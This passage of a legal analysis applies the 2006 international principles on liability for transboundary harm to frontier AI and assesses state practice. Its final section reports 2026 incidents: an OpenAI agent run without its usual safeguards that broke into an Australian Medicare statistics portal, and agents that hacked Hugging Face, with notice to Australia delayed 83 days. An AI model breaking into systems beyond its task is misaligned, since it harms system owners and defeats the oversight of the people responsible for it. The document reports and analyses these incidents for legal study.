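References to the Commission's work have continued since 2013. In 2019, Portugal's delegate summarised the Secretary-General's latest compilation, which covered the years from 2016. He said that national courts in two countries and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in an advisory opinion, had referred to "the articles and principles". Because he grouped the two texts together, it is unclear from his summary whether any of the decisions relied on the principles. In 2022, El Salvador said that the Inter-American Court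 had referred directly to the prevention articles in that opinion, when discussing how serious transboundary harm must be before the duty to prevent it applies.

New Zealand, Australia and Canada were more positive in 2022, saying that states consistently invoked both texts in national and international courts. They gave no example, and Türkiye said it had never invoked either text before an international body. No delegate in that debate named a judgment in which a court had used the principles to decide who should pay for damage. Supporters of the principles would have had good reason to mention such a judgment if one existed.

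Three other international cases came close to the subject. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advised on a state's obligations when it sponsors a company to explore the deep seabed. The Chamber considered how much care the sponsoring state must take, a question to which the prevention articles were relevant. It concluded that a state that has met its obligations is not liable for damage its contractor causes, even if some of the damage goes uncompensated. It noted that the Commission's work on lawful activities had not yet produced provisions making states liable for them, and suggested a trust fund to cover the uncompensated damage.

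The opinion is consistent with the principles but does not adopt them. Principle 4 does not make the state liable for what the operator cannot pay, and a trust fund resembles the additional funding that the principle recommends. Mexico's proposals for deep-sea mining are meant to cover the same shortfall by extending liability to the contractor's parent company.

In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to compensate Costa Rica for environmental damage. The judgment helps to show that harm to the environment itself can be compensated under international law, which supports the broad definition of damage in Principle 2. But Nicaragua had to pay because it had acted unlawfully on Costa Rican territory, so the award, like the Gulf War payments, is a weak precedent for lawful activities.

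The same Court had access to the principles when it prepared its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The case dossier includes UN General Assembly resolution 61/36 of 2006, under the heading "Transboundary harm from hazardous activities". The Court based its answer about the consequences of climate damage on the law of State responsibility, so that answer depends on a breach of an obligation. This may help countries that can prove such a breach, but it does not establish who should pay a victim when the state has done everything required of it.

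Governments also use the Commission's texts outside court. In the 2019 debate, Bosnia and Herzegovina objected to a Croatian plan to store radioactive waste about two miles from the Bosnian town of Novi Grad. The waste came from a nuclear plant in Slovenia that Croatia and Slovenia own jointly. The Bosnian delegate said the plan was at odds with article 3 of the prevention articles, which requires the State of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or minimise its risk. He did not rely on the principles. Since Principle 4 calls for financial security in advance, he could have asked Croatia who would pay the people of Novi Grad if the store leaked, and how much money was already set aside.

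### Treaties, guidelines and national laws

The principles were meant to work mainly through national laws and specific agreements, so court decisions are only part of the evidence of their use. Here too, supporters have claimed more influence for the principles than they have demonstrated. The United Kingdom told the Sixth Committee in 2010 that the European Union's directives on environmental impact and environmental liability reflected the prevention articles and the principles. But the liability directive dates from 2004, two years before the Commission adopted the final principles. The directive also leaves insurance optional, so it follows Principle 4 only in part.

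In 2010, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted guidelines to help countries write laws on liability for activities dangerous to the environment. They recommend several of the same measures as the Commission's principles, including response action, strict liability for operators and financial security. The guidelines are also voluntary, so they reinforce the Commission's advice without making it compulsory.

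It is hard to prove that the principles influenced a law, because the Commission took most of their content from existing treaties. A country that makes tanker owners strictly liable and requires them to insure may simply be carrying out the oil pollution conventions. In 2019, for example, Iran said that it had joined international agreements on liability for transporting petroleum, had developed domestic rules to go with them, and was working on further liability rules for hazardous activities. Iran could have taken the first two steps without the principles, and it did not say that they had guided the third.

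A law with features that the oil and nuclear treaties lack would be a more convincing sign that a state had used the principles. It might impose strict liability and compulsory insurance on every activity with a risk of significant transboundary harm, including industries that no treaty covers, and provide more money for foreign victims if the insurance ran out. Chile's statement that states have incorporated the principles would be much more persuasive if Chile had named even one such law.

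By contrast, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2010, matches the principles only in part. It covers damage to biological diversity from genetically modified organisms that cross borders. It requires operators to take response measures, much as Principle 5 does. But it lets each country choose between strict and fault-based civil liability, and leaves financial security to national law. In negotiating these binding rules for a new technology, governments accepted the emergency response more readily than the compensation scheme.

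India's comments in 2010 help explain this reluctance. India supported operator liability, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund paid for by industry and others. But it objected to the broad definition of damage and wanted to limit environmental claims to "actual damage". It thought including "impairment" of the environment would be a "stumbling block in developmental efforts". A state could therefore adopt most of Principle 4 while rejecting part of Principle 2, and a search for laws that copy the whole text would miss this partial adoption.

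### Why has uptake been low?

The principles' non-binding form does not fully explain why they have been used so little. The prevention articles are not a treaty either, and the Assembly has commended them in nearly the same words, yet parties and judges refer to them. Governments have also adopted many non-binding standards when they found them useful.

The contents of the two texts differ in legal weight. Several governments regard the duty to prevent transboundary harm as customary law, and Egypt called it an established customary rule in 2022. A lawyer can therefore cite the articles as evidence of what a state had to do. But if she cites Principle 4 to show that a state had to require insurance, her opponent can reply that the Commission only recommended it.

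The kind of dispute that reaches international courts matters at least as much. States usually go there to accuse each other of breaking the law, as Argentina did with Uruguay, whereas the principles cover damage that may occur without any breach. In the chemical plant example, the injured people would sue the company in a national court, which would apply a national statute. The judge would have no need to mention the principles even if the statute copied them. Few international decisions would therefore mention the principles even if they had shaped many national laws, but that does not explain why their supporters have so much trouble naming such laws.

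The United Kingdom argued that states already have what they need, citing regimes for nuclear accidents and regional rules on environmental assessment. It also argued that agreements tailored to particular activities work better than a general text. These arguments are persuasive for oil and nuclear power, where the specific rules are more detailed than the principles and provide money for compensation. They are much less persuasive for industries without such a regime, which are the industries the Commission wrote its residual text for. Chemical plants have no worldwide liability treaty comparable to the one for oil tankers, and neither does frontier AI.

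Governments also have little domestic reason to act. A law based on the principles would make domestic companies pay for insurance, mainly to benefit people abroad who cannot vote there. The country gains if its neighbours pass similar laws and an accident happens on their side of the border, but it cannot count on that. China touched on this in 2019, when it said that it shared the risks of transboundary harm with its many neighbours and was ready to cooperate. States can arrange such reciprocity more easily with a neighbour or within a region than through a text addressed to every state.

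Pemmaraju notes that states often fail to meet their duties of prevention because they lack scientific knowledge, technology or money. A government that cannot inspect its factories properly will also struggle to estimate their risks, set insurance requirements or run a compensation fund. Iran argued in 2019 that states would need time to develop liability laws, and that it was too early to turn either text into a convention.

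Some of the countries most interested in compensation face harm that the principles fit poorly. The Alliance of Small Island States wants to apply both texts to climate change, rising seas and plastic waste, and to interpret them in the light of equity. Its members suffer severely from the effects of fossil fuel emissions but produce, by its own account, less than 1 per cent of the global total. But the principles depend on identifying an operator who was in command of an activity when an incident occurred. Millions of companies and people contribute to a rising sea, and no single accident causes it. The islands have a strong moral claim, but they cannot use Principle 4 to identify who should pay them.

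Sierra Leone's complaint about circular reasoning explains why these problems persist. In 2010, Malaysia, China, Venezuela and Austria wanted to study state practice before deciding what to do with the principles. But the Assembly did not get a record of practice it could assess, partly because so few governments reported theirs. It has asked the Secretary-General to compile court decisions, where the principles are least likely to appear, and has relied on voluntary comments for information on national laws. Chile's proposed working group would examine legislation as well as judgments. Without such a survey, governments at the 2027 debate could again put off a decision because they lack evidence of state practice.

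## Does frontier AI development count as a hazardous activity under the principles?

Some frontier AI development probably counts as a hazardous activity under the principles. The case is strongest for a highly capable model that its developer runs with access to outside computer networks, because the model could damage equipment abroad without being instructed to. The case is weaker when a model only gives information to a person who then commits a crime, and very weak when the harm is confined to a database or comes from changing people's minds.

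### Training, internal use, deployment and release

Developing frontier AI involves several activities, and they are not equally dangerous. In training, a company uses huge amounts of data to gradually adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the file of finished weights and enough computers can run the model. The company may first use the model internally, for example to write software. In public deployment, it runs the model on servers to answer customers' requests, so it can refuse some requests and cut off customers it suspects of misuse. If it releases the weights instead, anyone can download them, and the company cannot take them back.

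The Commission's view that danger depends mainly on how and where people carry on an activity suits AI well. A model that is harmless on an isolated computer may endanger many people once it can run programs on the internet. Training can carry some of the same risk as use, because developers often have models practise tasks with real tools, and a model may reach other people's computers if the training environment is poorly isolated.

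Principle 5 expects the operator to help limit the damage after an accident. A company can switch off a model it runs itself, but once the weights are released, nobody can switch off the copies on thousands of private machines. A government applying the principles would therefore do better to assess each activity separately than to classify a whole company or "AI" in general.

### Is it lawful under international law?

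Frontier AI development easily meets the condition that international law must not prohibit the activity. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, explains that international law generally prohibits only what a state has agreed to give up, and states have not agreed to a general ban on building powerful AI. He proposes global "red lines", with weaponised and uncontainable AI as the most obvious candidates. If states made such a line binding, activities that crossed it would fall outside the principles, and the injured state would have to rely on State responsibility.

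The International Law Commission added in 2006 that the activities it had in mind have "an element of human causation". An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. Running an agent involves human causation even if it does something nobody intended, because people decided to build it, connect it to a network and start it. Similarly, running a chemical plant is still a human activity when a valve fails by accident.

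### How strong is the evidence of risk?

Some of the evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High". Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In a September 2026 system card (a safety document that accompanies a model), it treated the first as reached and the second, which concerns novel weapons, as not reached.

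These classifications measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause damage. A company may also have mixed motives for calling its product dangerous, since the label can impress customers as well as worry regulators. But the Commission's test is whether a properly informed observer would have seen the risk, and a developer that has put its own model in the top category can hardly argue later that such an observer would not have seen it.

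The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives more cautious support. It notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a test in which the model did help.

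The best evidence on the other side is a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It found no significant difference between people with and without help from AI models on its primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI already makes dangerous biology easy for beginners. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra, and a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. It also did not test what experts could do with AI, or what AI can do to computer networks.

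The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model can carry out the harmful steps of a cyberattack itself, so testing its abilities comes close to testing the danger. To make a pathogen, a person still has to obtain materials and do difficult work by hand.

### Can a risk count if nobody knows its probability?

Frontier AI would most naturally qualify as an activity with a low probability of disastrous harm, but nobody has a reliable figure for that probability. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the problem as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people cannot assign probabilities with any confidence. Tran adds that models change through retraining and use, so harm that was improbable at first may become probable later.

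Suppose two experts agree that a model could cause €20 billion of damage abroad, as much as the dam collapse in the earlier example. The first puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, for an average loss of €20 million a year. The second puts it at 1 in a million, for an average loss of €20,000 a year. The dam's average loss was €2 million a year, so the first expert considers the model ten times as risky as the dam, and the second considers it one-hundredth as risky. Even the lower figure is a hundred times the €200 a year of the tannery that probably fell outside the principles.

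The Commission did not, however, require a numerical estimate of probability, and it set no minimum probability for disastrous harm. It described an ultrahazardous activity as one whose danger people rarely expect to materialise but which could cause very grave harm if it did. Taken literally, this would cover any activity for which somebody can imagine a catastrophe. The limit has to come from the standard of a properly informed observer, who can distinguish a danger with a known mechanism from speculation.

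The history of nuclear power suggests that lawmakers can treat an activity as dangerous before they have good statistics. Tran recounts that private insurers were wary of the early American nuclear industry because they could not predict the possible damage, which might also cross borders. Congress still imposed a special liability scheme in 1957. But the comparison is imperfect because physicists already understood how a reactor could harm people, whereas experts still disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe, as Tran acknowledges.

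A risk can therefore count even if its probability is unknown, provided there is a plausible route to disaster and tests show that the model can carry out its main steps. A model that can break into well-defended control systems probably meets this standard, but being similar to such a model is not enough.

Developers also learn about a model's abilities gradually, so it matters when the risk must exist. In 2006, the International Law Commission wrote that the principles cover activities that "originally carried" a risk. A strict reading would exclude a model that seemed harmless when training began. But the principles have the same scope as the prevention articles, under which a safe activity can become hazardous later. On the better reading, a company that keeps running a model is carrying on a hazardous activity from the time an informed observer would recognise the model's dangerous abilities.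 This reading does not help with released weights, because if the danger comes to light a year after release, the developer may no longer be carrying on any activity, leaving only the people who run the copies doing so.

Governments cannot simply wait for developers to report what they find. The International Law Commission explained in 2001 that states have a continuing duty of prevention, which includes taking appropriate measures to identify risky activities. A state does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but one that never requires any testing would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. The 1996 draft, published by the United Nations, included a bracketed clause on activities without a particular risk. That clause would have made much of this argument unnecessary, but the Commission later dropped it.

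### Which country is the State of origin?

Suppose a Canadian company trains and runs a model in a data centre in Norway. A customer in Brazil gives the model a task, and while carrying it out the model damages a factory in Japan. Japan is clearly the affected State, but Canada, Norway and Brazil could each be the State of origin.

The Commission's usual preference for territory favors Norway as the State of origin, because the computers are there. Norway's government can inspect the building, but inspectors would learn little from looking at the machines. The company's engineers in Canada decide what to train, which tools to connect and when to stop, so they arguably carry out the activity there as well. Canada can also order the company to test its models. If only the location of the computers mattered, a developer could choose its State of origin by renting servers in a country with weak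 laws.

The International Law Commission recognised that questions of jurisdiction are complex and are sometimes the core of a dispute, and it did not claim to settle them all. States that share jurisdiction must each comply with the prevention articles, so it is probably best to treat both Canada and Norway as States of origin. However, the principles include no rule for how two such states should divide the duty to ensure compensation. China's 2010 suggestion that the location of the controlling company should count would also support including Canada.

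Public deployment strengthens the argument for considering more than the location of the servers. A company can spread its customers' requests over data centres in several countries, so the same request might run in Norway in the morning and in Ireland in the afternoon. It would be arbitrary if that difference changed which government had to notify Japan.

Brazil's position depends on what the customer did. If he only typed an ordinary request, it is hard to say that a hazardous activity took place in Brazil. If he downloaded released weights and ran them on his own computers, he is carrying out an activity there himself, and Brazil is its State of origin.

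Whether the damage is transboundary can depend on which activity is considered hazardous. Suppose the Brazilian runs the downloaded model and damages a factory in Brazil. If the hazardous activity is running the model, the damage is domestic and the principles do not apply, but if it is releasing the weights from Canada, the damage is transboundary. Tran gives a similar example. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's openly available model, and the chatbot gives inaccurate advice. Tran considers the local firm's liability relatively clear but the American company's unsettled.

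According to Tran, such cases make AI harm transboundary in its origin as well as its effects. Data, computing power and later modifications may all come from different countries, whereas the risks of ordinary cloud computing can be traced to an identifiable provider. This argument is persuasive for models that many parties modify or run, but less so for a frontier model that only its developer runs, because that developer is as identifiable as a cloud company.

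Chesterman worries that it may be impossible to link some AI systems to any jurisdiction. He suggests a global requirement that the conduct of AI systems remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one State. Such a rule would help in applying the principles, because without an identifiable State of origin, nobody has to notify the victims' government or make sure money is available.

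### Does AI cause harm through physical consequences?

This is the hardest condition for AI to meet. The Commission required the activity to have a physical quality and the harm to flow from that quality. Four hypothetical harms test what this could mean for a model run in one country:

- The model breaks into the control system of a foreign power grid and shuts it down, and patients die when a hospital loses electricity.
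- A criminal uses the model's advice to make a pathogen and starts an epidemic abroad.
- The model erases a foreign bank's records, and customers lose access to their savings.
- The model writes persuasive messages that sway a foreign election.

On a narrow reading, all four harms fall outside the principles. They result from information that the model produces and a machine or person then acts on, not from the data centre's physical qualities, such as heat and noise. The dangerous substance at the chemical plant was on the operator's own site, whereas in the grid example the dangerous energy is in the victims' own network and the model only triggers the harm.

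The purpose of the condition partly supports this reading. The Commission wanted to keep its subject manageable, and information can have almost unlimited effects. If harmful information counted, a government might call a foreign newspaper or a chatbot's political answers a hazardous activity and demand that the country they came from control them.

A wider reading starts from the Commission's aim of excluding harm from economic policy. Unlike a rise in interest rates, a power grid shutdown injures identifiable people, and engineers can trace it from one machine to the next. In its 2001 commentary, the Commission observed that people were becoming better at tracing the physical link between an activity and its effect, including "several intermediate links". It also accepted that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm. Both remarks suggest that a chain with several steps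 can still be physical, though neither was about software.

Requiring the dangerous energy to come from the operator's own site also seems wrong. Suppose a powerful radio transmitter interferes with railway signals in the next country and two trains collide. The energy that kills the passengers is in the trains, but most people would still call the collision a physical consequence of running the transmitter. An AI model that sends false commands to a power station interferes with it in much the same way, but through a cable.

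The wide reading still needs a limit, and a sensible one would be to require injury to people, damage to tangible property or harm to the environment in the other country. Without that limit, someone could argue that erasing a bank's records is physical because it changes the magnetic or electrical state of a disk. Every use of a computer changes something physical, so the condition would be meaningless. The International Law Commission wrote that property includes "movable and immovable property", which covers a ruined transformer, but it did not discuss whether data are property.

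| Harm abroad | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model shuts down a power grid and patients die | Outside | Inside |
| A criminal makes a pathogen with the model's help | Outside | Arguable, because a person intervenes |
| The model erases bank records | Outside | Probably outside, unless equipment or people suffer too |
| Persuasive messages sway an election | Outside | Outside |

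The grid shutdown may well fall within the wide reading, but only for some of its victims. The hospital patients suffered personal injury, but a factory that merely stood idle suffered pure economic loss, which the principles do not list as a head of damage. A further reason to exclude the election is that a distorted vote is not damage to persons, property or the environment, however serious it may be for the country.

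The wide reading fits the purpose of the condition better, at least for attacks that damage physical infrastructure, but the narrow reading is closer to the Commission's explanation. A government that did not want the principles to cover its AI companies would therefore have a respectable argument.

### Does a third party's crime break the link?

If a criminal uses an AI model to make a pathogen, the developer can say that the criminal caused the epidemic. The case of an AI agent that attacks the power grid without anyone telling it to is legally simpler, because there is no criminal to blame.

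The Commission's example of a weapons stockpile supports the developer, because firing the weapons is not a consequence of storing them. Giving a criminal useful advice seems even further removed from the harm than storing the weapon he uses.

However, the exceptions in existing treaties suggest that damage caused by a crime can still fall within a liability scheme. The usual exception for a third party's intentional wrongdoing would be unnecessary if the scheme already excluded crimes. The exception also protects only an operator that took all appropriate measures, so a developer that knew its safeguards were easy to evade and did nothing would struggle to rely on it.

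This argument works better for some crimes than for others. The treaty drafters were thinking of somebody who attacks a dangerous installation, such as a saboteur at a chemical plant. A hacker who takes over a company's AI agent and turns it against a foreign power grid is similar, because the model still does the damage. The argument is weaker in the pathogen example, because the criminal has made a new dangerous thing of his own.

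Nuclear law is much stricter. The legal scholar L. F. E. Goldie, whom the International Law Commission cites, wrote that the nuclear conventions lead liability back to the operator "no matter how long the chain of causation, nor how novel the intervening factors", with very few exceptions. Tran notes that none of these conventions excuses a nuclear plant's operator after a terrorist attack. But governments agreed to this rule expressly for one industry, and a court could not read it into a general text that leaves causation to national law.

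National tests of causation vary. The Commission described a gradual shift from asking whether the damage would have happened without the activity, to asking whether it was foreseeable, and then to asking only whether it is reasonable to attribute the damage to the activity. The last test gives victims of the epidemic a better chance. The first test would require them to show that the criminal would have failed without the model, and the developer could cite Hong and colleagues' trial to dispute that. The Commission also warned that compensation becomes less certain as the link between the incident and the damage weakens.

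A crime does not necessarily excuse the State of origin from its duty of care. The Commission relied on the *Alabama* arbitration, which concerned the care that neutral Britain had to take during the American Civil War to stop private persons from using its territory for hostile acts. The tribunal seemed to favour the American view, which called for "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". It also thought that a neutral state might have to amend its laws if they were inadequate. But Chesterman writes that, for AI, a state that has taken due care is not responsible for the malicious acts of rogue actors. Victims of such acts would then need the kind of compensation the principles recommend, if the principles apply to them.

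### Electricity and water

Data centres also have physical effects that do not depend on what the models can do. The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examined 247 AI-related projects announced between 2018 and 2025 and estimated that in their first year they shifted 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 1.78 billion litres of water use across borders. It argues that these amounts meet the threshold of "appreciable harm" for the customary duty to prevent transboundary damage.

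This approach avoids the argument about software but has other problems. The harm must be "significant" and occur in another state's territory. If an American company's data centre drains a reservoir in Chile, the principles do not apply, even though the company is foreign, because Chile is both the State of origin and the state where the damage occurs. They might apply if the centre drew its water from a river that flows on into Argentina. The centre's carbon dioxide emissions do cross borders, but they mix with everyone else's, which is the same obstacle small island states face over climate change.

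The preprint's figures also need checking. It gives a median difference of 348 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is several hundred times what a coal-fired power station emits. The intended unit is probably grams. Even if the totals are right, they describe the environmental harm from a large industry, not the sudden disasters that lead people to call frontier AI hazardous.

### Is the comparison with dangerous industries sound?

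Chesterman applied the law of transboundary harm to AI early on. He argues that, without a treaty, a state must take due care to prevent an AI system from harming other states, and must notify them if the threat materialises. His examples range from a system that pollutes a river to a general AI that seizes military assets. He cites the prevention articles for the duty to notify, but doubts that a warning would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

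He bases the duty of care on customary law as stated by the International Court of Justice, so he does not have to decide whether software has physical consequences. The requirement of physical consequences limits the Commission's two texts, and the customary duty may well be wider. A state could therefore have to supervise an AI company carefully even if the principles did not cover the company's work. But this duty would not give victims a claim to compensation if the state had fulfilled it.

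*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from states' obligation under human rights law to protect people's lives. It notes that the European Court of Human Rights has applied this obligation to a natural disaster, so the threat does not have to come from a person. It also cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activities that originate in their territory. It concludes that this "clearly" includes the threat from AI development. That is too confident, since the Inter-American Court was dealing with environmental damage, but the reasoning is plausible for threats to life. The argument does not help the bank's customers and, like Chesterman's, depends on a failure by the state.

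Tran looks at compensation and is more doubtful about borrowing from older industries. The models Tran examines include nuclear liability, vaccine injury schemes and the handling of financial crises, but not the 2006 principles. Nuclear law concentrates liability on large, well-funded installations, whereas AI often reaches the public through smaller companies that adapt somebody else's model and may be unable to prevent or pay for a disaster. Tran also asks whether strict liability suits risks that are unpredictable and that developers cannot prevent, and whether it would slow an important industry. Still, Tran expects that effective schemes for AI will probably combine strict liability with shared funds.

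These doubts are mostly about the remedy, and a dangerous activity does not become safe because its operators are small. The objection about unpredictable risks is more serious because it also affects whether the activity counts as hazardous. But if neither the developer nor the victim could have prevented the harm, that is not a reason to leave the whole loss with the victim, who did not choose the risk and does not profit from it.

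Tran also expects disputes about what counts as an "AI incident". Tran's examples of cross-border harm include the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The drafters of a special treaty on AI would have to decide whether to cover such a complaint along with blackouts and epidemics. The principles do not need a definition of an AI incident because they apply to five listed kinds of damage, which do not include injury to a person's reputation.

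## What would the principles have required after the cross-border AI incidents of 2026?

The principles would probably not have required anyone to pay compensation after the best-documented cross-border AI incident of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, because the agent did hardly any damage of the kinds they cover. The main failure was that Australia did not hear about the break-in until 83 days later. Principle 5 deals with late warnings, but it addresses governments, not companies, and applies only if an incident causes significant damage abroad or is likely to.

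### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent was running internally, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from documents the government tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

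OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training incidents. It had begun the review after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon.

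The table breaks down the delay. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest, so it may have known about it for longer than the 29 days shown.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The breach had happened, but OpenAI had not yet recorded it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia |
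| 10 to 15 September | 5 days 15 hours | Services Australia had the email, but the portal was still online |

The prime minister's office heard only on 19 September. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the company sent its email.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon now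 thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information, which is the view the International Law Commission took of warnings between states in 2006.

### Was there damage?

Nobody was hurt and the environment was not harmed, so the only losses left to consider are damage to property and the cost of the response. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and had written a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything, and adding a small file to a server hardly counts as damage to property.

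The agent obtained information that Australia had not published. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that this included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) reports that the information later became available to the public. If the government was going to publish it anyway, losing control of it for a few months did Australia very little harm.

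More sensitive data would not necessarily have changed the legal answer. If the agent had copied patients' medical records, the patients could have suffered badly, but loss of privacy is not one of the five heads of damage in Principle 2. They would have had to show a further harm, such as a psychiatric illness that a court would accept as personal injury.

Australia's best claim would be for response costs. Services Australia's staff confirmed the weakness, searched the logs and took the portal offline. The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. But the Commission associated claims for response costs mainly with environmental harm, and it described response measures as steps that follow transboundary damage. OpenAI could reply that there was no damage to limit.

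That reply is not very attractive. A town that hears of a chemical spill upstream has to test its drinking water, and the test costs the same even if the water is clean. Reimbursing the town only if the water was contaminated would discourage the quick response that the Commission wanted.

Even on this generous view, Australia could recover only the reasonable costs of responding. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected platform. If checking the logs cost A$500,000 and replacing the old system cost A$3 million, OpenAI might owe the A$500,000 but probably not the A$3 million, because the system was already out of date.

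### Was it significant, and was it physical?

Services Australia rated the breach's impact as "low", and Marles called it "relatively minor". Both had reason to reassure the public, but nothing in OpenAI's account contradicts them. The harm therefore seems to fall short of the "real detrimental effect" the Commission required.

Australia could point out that the Commission allowed the meaning of "significant" to vary by place and period. The Straits Times describes Medicare as a prized and trusted institution, so Australians may care more about an intrusion into it than people elsewhere would. But the Commission also wanted effects to be measurable by objective standards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was judging OpenAI's conduct when he called the incident "obviously unacceptable", and conduct can be unacceptable without causing much damage.

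The breach also fails the physical consequences requirement on both the narrow and the wide reading. It harmed no people or equipment. The portal went offline only because Australia switched it off as a precaution, and its usual visitors were researchers and academics.

None of this shows that running such an agent is safe. Running a chemical plant is still hazardous when a leak turns out to be harmless, and inspectors can learn something about the valves from the leak. Here, an agent got past the blocks on a real government system, and Kwon accepted that Australia might never have noticed if OpenAI had not written. The breach should raise an informed observer's estimate of the probability of another intrusion. It is much weaker evidence about the probability of a disaster, because the agent never reached a system on which lives depended.

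### Who was the operator?

OpenAI was clearly the operator. It was running the agent itself, so there was no customer or downloader who might share the role.

The Commission defined control as the power or authority to manage, direct or oversee an activity. OpenAI had control in this sense, even though the agent did things the company never intended. If a company stopped being the operator when it lost control of an activity, hardly any accident would have an operator. OpenAI set the task and decided which safeguards to use. Since the breach, it has begun to monitor models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet.

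### Which government should have warned Australia?

The United States is the obvious State of origin, because OpenAI ran the agent from there. If the computers were in another country, that country would arguably share the role. If the incident had met the threshold, the American government should have notified the Australian government.

The failure for which OpenAI apologised therefore did not, strictly speaking, violate Principle 5. Under that principle, the operator is expected to give the facts to its own government, which then warns others. But the Commission said it did not mean to stop an operator, "including a transnational corporation", from reacting first, so OpenAI's email was compatible with the principle. The email was also close to what the Commission wanted in a warning, since it described the breach, assessed its effects and offered a briefing. It would not, however, have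 replaced a notice from the US government.

Prompt notice from the American government could have saved at most 29 days. OpenAI had not recorded the breach during the 54 days before that, so only better monitoring would have helped then. After 12 August, the American government's position would depend on what it knew, or would have known if it had required companies to report such incidents.

A notice between governments would probably also have reached ministers sooner than an email to a public inbox. But Australia was slow too. Principle 5(d) requires an affected state to take all feasible steps to limit the damage, and the portal stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived. If a criminal had used the same weakness on 14 September, Australia would have struggled to claim the resulting loss from OpenAI.

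Principle 5 may not have applied at all, because it requires damage to be at least likely. In mid-August OpenAI knew that its agent had been inside a government server. Services Australia held the logs that could confirm what the agent had done there, and its staff later searched them to check OpenAI's account. An affected state may therefore need the warning to find out whether there is any damage. It would be sensible to read "likely" as including incidents whose effects the affected state has not yet had a chance to check, but the word does not naturally mean that.

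The Commission set the threshold to prevent frivolous claims. This is a good reason to limit lawsuits but a weak one to limit warnings, which take little effort to send. The best argument for keeping the threshold is that there are so many incidents that officials might stop reading diplomatic notes carefully if each incident led to one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Governments could deal with this by sending urgent warnings at once and listing minor incidents in a regular report.

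### Where could Australia sue?

Australia could claim its own costs, and Principle 6 would give it equal access to American courts. The French government made a similar claim in the United States after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, seeking its clean-up costs from the oil company. Australia could also sue at home if its own courts accepted the case, but it might then need an American court to enforce the judgment.

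Strict liability would help Australia more than the choice of court would, because it is still uncertain whether the breach was illegal. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Arab 48 says the legal position is unclear. Under Principle 4, Australia would not have to show that OpenAI had broken a law or been careless. It would have to prove that the agent caused the damage, and OpenAI has admitted what the agent did. If the claim failed, it would be because the damage was too small or of the wrong kind.

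For a sum like A$500,000, a negotiated payment would make more sense than a lawsuit in California. Principle 6(4) allows such settlements, and OpenAI could pay without admitting liability.

### Hugging Face: did any damage cross a border?

The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. To the extent that the agents ran in the United States and harmed Hugging Face there, the damage was domestic and the principles do not apply to it, however serious it was.

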